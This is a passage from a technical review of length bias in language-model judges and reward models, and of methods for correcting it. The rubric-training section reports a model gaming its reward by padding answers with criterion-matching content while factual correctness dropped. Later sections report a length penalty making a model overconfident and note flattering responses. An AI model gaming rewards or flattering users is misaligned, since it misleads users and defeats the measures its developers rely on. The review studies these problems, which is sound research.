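So a taste for padding is not common to all model judges. With only 50 pairs, Claude's apparent preference for brevity amounts to a difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for that. (Soumik first calculated these scores by position instead of length, and because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, every judge seemed to prefer brevity.)

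In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude reward completeness but not padding. The result is less informative about the other three, since a judge biased toward long answers would also choose the full one.

Judges that did not prefer padded answers did not necessarily agree with people more often. With a basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 matched human choices in 58% of 400 comparisons, the lowest share of the five judges. Asking it to reason step by step, score several criteria and judge each pair in both orders raised this to 70%. None of the methods Soumik tried reduced the preference for padding in every judge.

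Tripathi and colleagues also found that a judge's ranking depends on whether it compares two answers or rates each one separately. They rewrote the answer a judge had rejected in denser, more elaborate language without changing its facts. When four open models chose between the two answers, they switched to the rewritten one 35% of the time on average. When the same models rated each answer separately, the order changed in 9% of cases. Rewrites that sounded more confident or more flattering had almost the same effect.

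This is a point in favour of ratings, but it may not hold for every kind of judge. Comparisons seem to work better for human annotators. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) also found comparisons consistently more reliable than ratings for models that judge speech, even though these models had significant verbosity and position biases.

### Whether length causes the cycles

None of these studies shows that a judge's preference for length causes its cycles. Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles to the order of the answers and to difficulty in telling similar answers apart. They suggest that a preference for length may even reduce cycles. Once both orders are averaged, a weak judge such as GPT-3.5-Turbo may rely on fixed preferences, including one for longer answers, which would keep its choices transitive. This fits the mathematics because a fixed bonus for each word adds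 nothing to a cycle sum.

The regression for AlpacaEval assumes a different kind of preference. Its tanh term levels off as the length difference grows, so it can produce cycles. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected further increases in the length difference to matter less and less, but they did not report testing this assumption. When they set the length difference to zero, only differences between scores remain, so the corrected results must have a zero cycle sum on every instruction.

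The regression in *Skewed Score*, which has a separate length coefficient for each judge, could settle the question. It gives each pair of chatbots its own term instead of scoring each chatbot, so it allows cycles. The paper demonstrates this only on simulated data, in which the three chatbots had a consistent order. Researchers could fit the regression to a round-robin tournament like that of Xu and colleagues, with and without a length term that levels off. If length causes part of the inconsistency, the sums of the pair terms around each cycle should move closer to zero when the regression includes the length term.

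## Length in reward models and in the models trained on them

A reward model that favours long answers can distort both a ranking and the way a chatbot trained with it writes. A slight preference for length in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model's scores, and the chatbot can then write far longer answers than any in the data.

### From labels to scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the role of length throughout RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack's labels come from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD has no annotators, because a language model wrote the "preferred" answers when instructed to be helpful and the "rejected" answers when instructed to be unhelpful.

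| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

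On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer predicts people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the answers' length, so length accounted for roughly half of the variation in scores. The reward model predicted people's choices only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer did. The simulations with known preferences showed that a reward model can learn to favour length even from correct labels.

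Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy examples dominates the learning. During training, they tracked how far the reward model scored each preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the model had usually given the higher score to the longer answer, whether that answer was the preferred or the rejected one.

This pattern shows that the model relied on length, but any model that scores by length would produce it, whichever examples it had learned from. Singhal and colleagues ran a better test by training a new reward model on only the low-confidence pairs. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. The easy examples can therefore explain only part of the reliance on length.

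### How much of the reward gain came from length

RLHF raised the reward on all three datasets. To see how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained. That figure rests on few comparisons because the two sets of answers hardly overlapped in length, but a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model gave a similar result, 15%. More of the gain remained on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit and the model had to increase its reward in other ways.

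They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

The reward is highest at the target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A set of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's answers to 500 prompts:

| Method | Win rate on WebGPT | Win rate on Stack | Win rate on RLCD |
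|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length formula as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without the penalty for drift | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so the formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

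The simulated annotators may favour length, but this cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the model trained with the formula wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting model. The longest of eight answers was even longer but won less than half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty prevents the model from using repetition and other filler, so it has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

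### Why DPO writes longer answers than its training data

DPO lengthens answers too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue dataset, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary dataset. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogues, the length nearly doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training made the answers longer without raising it.

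A gap of three or four tokens in the data seems far too small to cause this, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the starting model's answers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 30, and people's choices add half a point per hundred words and depend on nothing else. The longer answer then wins only 54% of the time, and preferred answers are on average just 4.5 words longer than rejected ones. By the earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), the average rises from 100 words to 145 if β is 0.1 and lengths follow a bell curve. In general, as long as score differences are small and the compared answers come from the starting model,

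increase in average length ≈ (average preferred length − average rejected length) ÷ β

When β is 0.1, the formula gives increases of about 39 and 27 tokens for the two datasets. These increases are less than a doubling but of the right order of magnitude, even though real lengths don't follow a bell curve and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The formula also agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that smaller values of β produced longer answers.

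Their explanation is that the model's implicit reward, the score that DPO computes from the two language models, correlates more strongly with length on unfamiliar text. On answers from the dataset, this score had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained model had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the score's variation. As the model's answers move away from the dataset, longer ones would then score higher.

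However, part of this correlation could arise without any preference for length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens of how much more probable training has made each one. When the trained model writes an answer, it mostly picks tokens that training made more probable, so the sum tends to grow with every token. A separate reward model doesn't compute its score this way, so scoring the same answers with one would be a useful check.

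### Correlation with length

The easiest way to check a reward model for length bias is to score many answers and correlate the scores with their lengths. But longer answers may deserve higher scores, and a correlation across prompts also reflects differences in how long an answer each prompt requires.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how misleading it can be to estimate the effect of length by comparing long and short texts. In place of a reward model, they used a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should depend very little on length. When they selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive, the comparison showed a large apparent effect of length, which grew as they strengthened the link between length and positivity.

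Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of differences between prompts. In *One Bias After Another*, five reward models each scored 64 answers per AlpacaEval prompt, and the absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, so the link between length and score seems much weaker than in 2023, although the prompts and the models that wrote the answers also differed.

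### Matched pairs

The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another*, mentioned earlier, uses matched pairs of solutions that are meant to differ only in length. A Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both versions of the correct one:

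| Reward model | Correct answer wins when concise | Correct answer wins when verbose | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and picked the correct answer mostly when it was longer. The four newer models showed the opposite pattern, which the paper attributes to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time, lost the least accuracy, while AllenAI-Llama-8B fell almost to chance.

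*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for longer texts, also found that the effect of length varies between reward models, so it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favours long answers.

Matched pairs have weaknesses too. The instruction for the verbose version was to add explanation and context, so the two correct solutions differ in content as well as length. A small model may also introduce mistakes when it expands a solution. The test requires questions with checkable answers, so it can't easily cover advice or essays, where the value of extra words is hardest to judge.

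The two methods can also give conflicting results for the same reward model. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length, although it penalised verbosity in the mathematics test. One likely reason is that longer answers in the general test set are often better.

### Rewriting an answer to change its length

For open-ended questions, researchers can ask a language model to make an answer longer or shorter without changing anything else. Any difference between the two versions' reward scores should then be due to length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) used such a prompt to lengthen preferred answers while keeping their facts, stance and topic. It also tested whether reward models penalise off-topic answers even when they are longer or more polished.

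Language models rarely change just one thing when they rewrite a text. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a reward model gave a film review full of typos a score of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the first letter was worth 2 points.

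Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The comparison between the first and second rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both have clean spelling. For length, the procedure is:

1. Ask the language model to shorten a long answer.
2. Ask it to lengthen the shortened answer again.
3. Subtract the score of the shortened answer from the score of the lengthened one.
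4. Treat short answers in the same way but in the opposite order, and average over all the answers.

Reber and colleagues applied this method to several well-ranked reward models of the time and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. They conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of how people measured it.

That conclusion may go too far. They prove that the method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of everything else. The first assumption is plausible for spelling but harder to accept for length, because a model that shortens an answer has to leave something out, and one that lengthens it usually adds something. These changes don't cancel, so the estimate still mixes the effect of extra words with that of extra content.

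Making an answer longer can also have a different effect from making it shorter, so Reber and colleagues define separate averages for answers that start out short and answers that start out long. The average for short answers is more relevant for predicting what training will do to a chatbot that writes briefly.

### Why an audit cannot predict a trained model's behaviour

All of these methods test a reward model on answers chosen in advance. During training, the chatbot moves towards whatever answers score highest, and these may differ considerably from the test answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that, because of this gap, no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show whether an attempt to correct a bias removed it, moved it to another feature such as a confident tone, or went too far, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

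The paper recommends using the corrected reward either to train a model or to select the best of many answers, with at least two different starting models. The auditor would then measure changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that the correction worked.

### Rubrics in place of learned rewards

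Some developers now avoid learned preferences by using rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, annotators don't compare pairs of answers, so their preference for length can't enter through such comparisons. Answers still grew longer in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. The average answer went from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

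A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to criteria that reward correctness or the absence of something unwanted. Adding a paragraph to an answer might meet another criterion, and the answer usually loses no points if the paragraph is irrelevant or contains a mistake. For answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence criteria met, and essentially none with the share of correctness and absence criteria met.

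Three leading language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

These judges were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so they were not neutral about length. The study is also correlational, with one training run per setting. But *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. A model trained on ordinary rubric rewards won only 10.6% of comparisons against its untrained version on one set of medical questions, and 22.1% on another.

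Length may be more a symptom of the problem than its source. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a version of rubric training that made answers 42% shorter did not make them more appropriate to the question. The paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" and attributes the problem to adding up separate criteria. By contrast, imitating the good answers in the same dataset raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3.

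Reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose responses shrank almost to nothing when it was rewarded only for the final result, but grew without limit when it was trained with rubric rewards and no length penalty.

### Whether chat models are too wordy

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured excess length in chatbots' replies. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Some are too vague to answer, such as "help", and call for a brief question in return. Others ask for a single fact, and others for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still clear and sufficient, and counted how many characters a chatbot wrote beyond it. They took the median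 for each of the three types of prompt and averaged the medians.

| Model | Overall excess (characters) | Vague messages | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models tested. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added bullet points about Jupiter's size. All the models in the table are among the ten most concise, and even GPT-5.2's excess is only about fifteen words. Excess length also differed greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. For example, GLM-4.7 added almost nothing to a line of code but wrote at length in reply to vague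 messages.

Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tend to be wordier, but the trend is weak. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between release date and wordiness was 0.21, which chance could produce (p ≈ 0.12). The results also don't show that preference training is responsible, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with human feedback too. The prompts don't test whether chatbots write too much when a question needs a full answer.

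The study covers only models from December 2025 or earlier, so it leaves out the leading chatbots of late 2026. Running the same test on one model before and after preference training would show more directly whether that training adds the extra words.

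## Trials of methods that correct for length

Developers can correct for length in the training objective, the reward model, or the comparisons they train on. Most trials report shorter answers or a weaker link between reward and length. Fewer show that the answers improved, and some corrections did harm that the usual tests would miss.

### Length penalties and averages in the objective

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per word or character:

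corrected reward = reward − α × length

Subtracting a penalty of α per word from the reward needs no new data and no change to the reward model, but somebody has to choose α. The penalty exactly cancels the bias if the reward model adds α per word to every answer. If α is too large, the corrected reward favours answers that are too short.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues built the penalty into its loss. The best policy for a penalised reward multiplies each original probability by e^((r − α × length)/β). Solving for r gives DPO's usual score plus α × length, so the prediction for a pair becomes

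log-odds of the preferred answer = DPO's score difference + α × (preferred length − rejected length)

Suppose α is 0.005 per word. At the start of training, DPO's score difference is zero, and every vote normally produces a push of 0.5. With the extra term, a preferred answer that is 100 words longer already has a 62% predicted chance of winning, so the push is only 0.38. If the preferred answer is 100 words shorter, the push is 0.62. Votes for shorter answers therefore change the model more. The term adds almost no computation to a training run, but trying another value of α takes another run.

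SimPO, a variant of DPO from 2024, uses an average instead of a penalty:

score = β × log(probability of the answer) ÷ number of tokens

DPO's score is a sum over tokens, so if training makes every token 2% more probable, the score of a 200-token answer rises twice as much as that of a 100-token answer. SimPO averages over tokens instead, so both scores rise equally. SimPO also drops the comparison with the original model, which saves memory but removes the penalty for drifting away from it. Averaging can still favor longer answers, because padding a sentence with very predictable words raises its average. In simulations by Dumoulin and colleagues, the same kind of averaging turned an extreme preference for short sentences into a moderate preference for long ones.

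### Corrections in the reward model

ODIN, another method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Developers train the model so that the sum of the outputs predicts people's choices, one output correlates with length, and the other does not. They then discard the length output and use the other as the reward. This requires training a new reward model, and potentially another for every bias discovered later.

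Three newer methods work on a reward model that is already trained. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues (2025), treats each score as a true reward plus a term that depends only on length. A regression estimates the length term from the scores of answers of similar length, and the developer subtracts this estimate from the score. The method requires no labels or retraining.

The second comes from *One Bias After Another* and changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers h from which it computes the score. The researchers average h over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise correct ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then remove it from every new answer:

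corrected h = h − (overlap of p and h) × p

The third, from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), changes the activity of individual neurons. The researchers used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length or with one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median. This affects less than 2% of the neurons and requires no retraining, though the researchers searched over 100 settings to choose how many neurons to replace.

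Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with the calibration and with a penalty of 0.001 per character. They used RM-Bench, a set of test pairs in which the better answer is either more elaborate than the worse one ("easy") or plainer ("hard"), with "normal" pairs matched in style. They also had each version of a reward model called FsfairX pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO:

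| Correction | Accuracy, easy pairs | Accuracy, hard pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Trained model's length-controlled win rate | Its uncorrected win rate | Its average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
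| Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The plain penalty did surprisingly well, raising overall accuracy and giving the best length-controlled win rate. It lowered the uncorrected win rate, but that means little because that measure rewards length. The calibration replaced one bias with another, taking the reward model from 39 points more accurate on the easy pairs than on the hard ones to 20 points less accurate.

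Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron method as free of such trade-offs, but in this test that is largely because it had so little effect. The gap between easy and hard pairs grew slightly, and the trained model's answers were only 1% shorter. The method changed far more neurons in a second reward model, GRM, than in FsfairX. With GRM, the gap shrank by about two points and the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, still below the 44.5% reached with the plain penalty.

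Removing a direction had clearer effects on the reward models themselves. For DeBERTa, the old model that strongly favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N answers to the same prompt, with N set to 64. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for four of five reward models. On mathematics problems, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

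The method lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also needs suitable examples for each kind of task. For the AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers computed a new direction from other AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

### Changes to the training data

Developers can also remove comparisons that the longer answer won until longer answers win half the time. In WebGPT, where the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, this would mean removing about 11% of all comparisons.

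Balancing can create a bias against length. In an earlier example, annotators judged by quality alone, better answers tended to be longer, and the fitted model correctly gave length no weight. Removing about 12% of those pairs, all with longer winners, makes winners and losers equally long on average. If the leads in quality and length follow bell curves, the fitted length weight then falls from zero to about −0.2, half the size of the quality weight. This happens because balancing removed only pairs that longer answers had won, so in the remaining data they win less often than their quality would predict.

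Careful curation can do better but is expensive. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the developers of a recent series of reward models selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million.

Wang and colleagues instead keep every comparison and change how much each one counts. Their method, patterning, has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons.
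2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit the pair better also do better on each part of RM-Bench.
3. Use these relationships to calculate weights for the pairs that should improve accuracy on hard pairs and reduce it on easy ones.
4. Train the reward model again with these weights.

They tried this on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and repeated each training run five times. One version set a target for each of the three difficulty levels. The other had 15 targets, one for each level in each of five kinds of task:

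| Training | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell 14.0 points on easy ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if the original accuracy on easy pairs came from a preference for elaborate answers. But the researchers calculated the weights from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer test of side effects, and accuracy on it fell in both versions.

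Patterning takes two training runs and a measurement for every pair. Developers can do this work once for several models, because the weights from Gemma 2 9B also worked for the versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters and partly for Llama 3.1 8B. The weights also help diagnose problems. When accuracy collapsed on one group of safety questions, Wang and colleagues used them to trace most of the damage to a small class of training pairs.

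### Why a tie reduces the weight on length

Moya and colleagues proposed tie training as a remedy for spurious features. It adds pairs of equally good answers with randomly chosen winners. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of quality and length, with a weight of 0.2 on length. In a tie where one answer is longer by one unit, the model gives the longer answer a 55% chance of winning.

A vote for the longer answer pushes the length weight up by 0.45, and a vote for the shorter one pushes it down by 0.55. Random labels make the two votes equally common, so the average push is −0.05. If the weight were −0.2, the average push would be +0.05. The pushes cancel only when the weight is zero. Neither vote pushes the quality weight, because the push on each weight is multiplied by the difference in its feature, and the two answers have the same quality.

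Training on ties and ordinary comparisons together can still change the quality weight indirectly. With m, n and r as before (the preferred answers' average leads in quality and length, and the average product of the two leads), the conditions for the best fit become

quality weight + r × length weight = 2m

r × quality weight + (1 + k) × length weight = 2n

where k is the number of ties per ordinary pair times the average squared length gap in the ties. The first equation is the same as without ties. Solving the two gives

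length weight = 2 × (n − r × m) / (1 + k − r²)

Ties therefore shrink the length weight without changing its sign. The next table shows this for two of the earlier cases, with tied answers that differ in length by one unit. In the first case, length and quality are unrelated (m = 0.2, n = 0.1, r = 0). In the second, better answers tend to be longer (m = 0.2, n = 0.15, r = 0.5).

| Ties per ordinary pair | Quality weight, unrelated | Length weight, unrelated | Quality weight, related | Length weight, related |
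|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

In the second case, the quality weight rises because quality regains credit that had gone to length.

When a model measures quality imprecisely and uses length to compensate, training on ties slightly lowers its accuracy on familiar data but protects against a change in the relationship between length and quality. In the earlier example of this kind, the better answer led by 0.046 points on average. Adding one tie per ordinary pair lowers this lead to 0.043 if longer answers remain better, but raises it from 0.023 to 0.032 if the relationship reverses.

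### Trials of tie training

Moya and colleagues tried ties on their invented hotels, where training had taught a model to rely on irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby:

| Irrelevant details in the test | Correct choices without ties | Correct choices with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Go with value, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Unrelated to value | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

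The improvement is large, but the pattern across the three tests is odd. A model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same in all three, and one that still relied on them a little should do worst in the last. In a separate test with a small neural network, ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlations were reversed.

Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that a model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same score. They therefore train a model without ties, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and retrain from scratch with the ties that have the largest score gaps included. They prove that, on average, no other selection based only on the score gaps is better, provided the differences within ties follow a suitable bell curve and the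 ties have little total weight.

In a new version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. A second task trained a model to prefer safe answers, which usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. When the safe answers had fewer emojis instead, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selection requires a second training run but fewer ties. In the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

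Neither paper tested length, for which ties are much harder to make. Deleting an emoji doesn't change what an answer says, but lengthening an answer usually adds some content or makes it more tedious. Moya and colleagues say that approximate ties also help, but they call making ties on a large scale an open problem. Two related methods from 2025 already add neutral pairs or answers rewritten to a different length. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that both keep many of the added pairs, which makes training more expensive.

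### When a correction goes too far

As with style control on leaderboards, a single correction can't suit every prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per hundred words to every answer. Subtracting the same amount is right when someone asks for the date of an event, but it removes deserved credit when someone asks for a tutorial in which each extra hundred words is worth 0.5 points.

*One Bias After Another* reports that Bu and colleagues (2025) observed that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and then perform poorly in later use. They propose an adaptive correction instead. The Skywork reward models, which penalised verbose correct solutions in the mathematics test, are an example of overcorrection because their developers trained them on the 26 million curated comparisons.

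A correction can also go too far in some cases even when it looks right on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested the calibration by Huang and colleagues with five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection and RLHF compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference. On mathematics problems, all five models instead favoured longer answers.

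A likely reason is that typical answer lengths and scores differ between prompts. If questions that require long answers also tend to get higher scores, the overall trend exaggerates the effect of length within a prompt, and subtracting that trend penalizes long answers. If difficult problems produce long answers with low scores, subtracting the trend gives long answers a bonus. The length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for two reward models and fell for two others, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

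### A penalty that made a model overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* also describes a failure that measurements of length alone can't reveal. A feature such as a confident tone may correlate with length, so a correction for length can change that feature too. The paper calls this bias substitution, and demonstrates it with a plain length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens ÷ 100

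The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, four times for each value. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Between the runs with no penalty and those with the strongest, the results changed as follows:

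| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the model's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed changed by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the harm.

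The paper's explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already give it lower scores. In *One Bias After Another*, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A length penalty might also encourage flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

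The experiment does not show that overconfidence made the trivia answers worse. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way, for instance by making the model less likely to recall relevant facts before it answered. The experiment also used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, whose developers had already tried to remove its preference for length, so a further penalty was likely to overcorrect.

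### Why a fixed test set can't show whether a correction worked

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses an example with three features (length, confidence and quality) to prove that scores on a fixed set of answers are not enough. Confidence has no value in itself. The reward model adds up all three features, and the correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality.

By the formula for the best policy, training raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by minus its covariance with length, divided by β, and the same holds for quality. These covariances depend on the answers that the starting model tends to write. With β equal to 1 and every feature on a standard scale, four starting models give four different outcomes:

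| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every test answer are the same in all four cases, so any score calculated from them must also be the same, however large or varied the test set is.

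In the third row, confidence falls along with length, although "substitution" suggests it would rise. The paper's definition counts a change in either direction. The proof also works if longer answers are less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, in which case confidence rises by 0.5. That case is closer to the experiment.

The paper surveyed 30 published works. In five of them, including those by Singhal and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Bu and colleagues, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, the calibration and the removal of a direction, the evidence comes from the paper's own tests, in which removing a direction still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 works showed that quality improved after training or selection but did not report enough about other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality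 after training or selection.

### The recommended evaluation

Besides testing the corrected reward in training or selection, as described earlier, the paper recommends several more specific checks:

- **Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction.** Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. A corrected reward might therefore seem safer only because it is weaker.
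- **Try weaker versions of the correction.** If removing half of the length term improves quality and removing all of it reduces quality, the correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction removes useful information.
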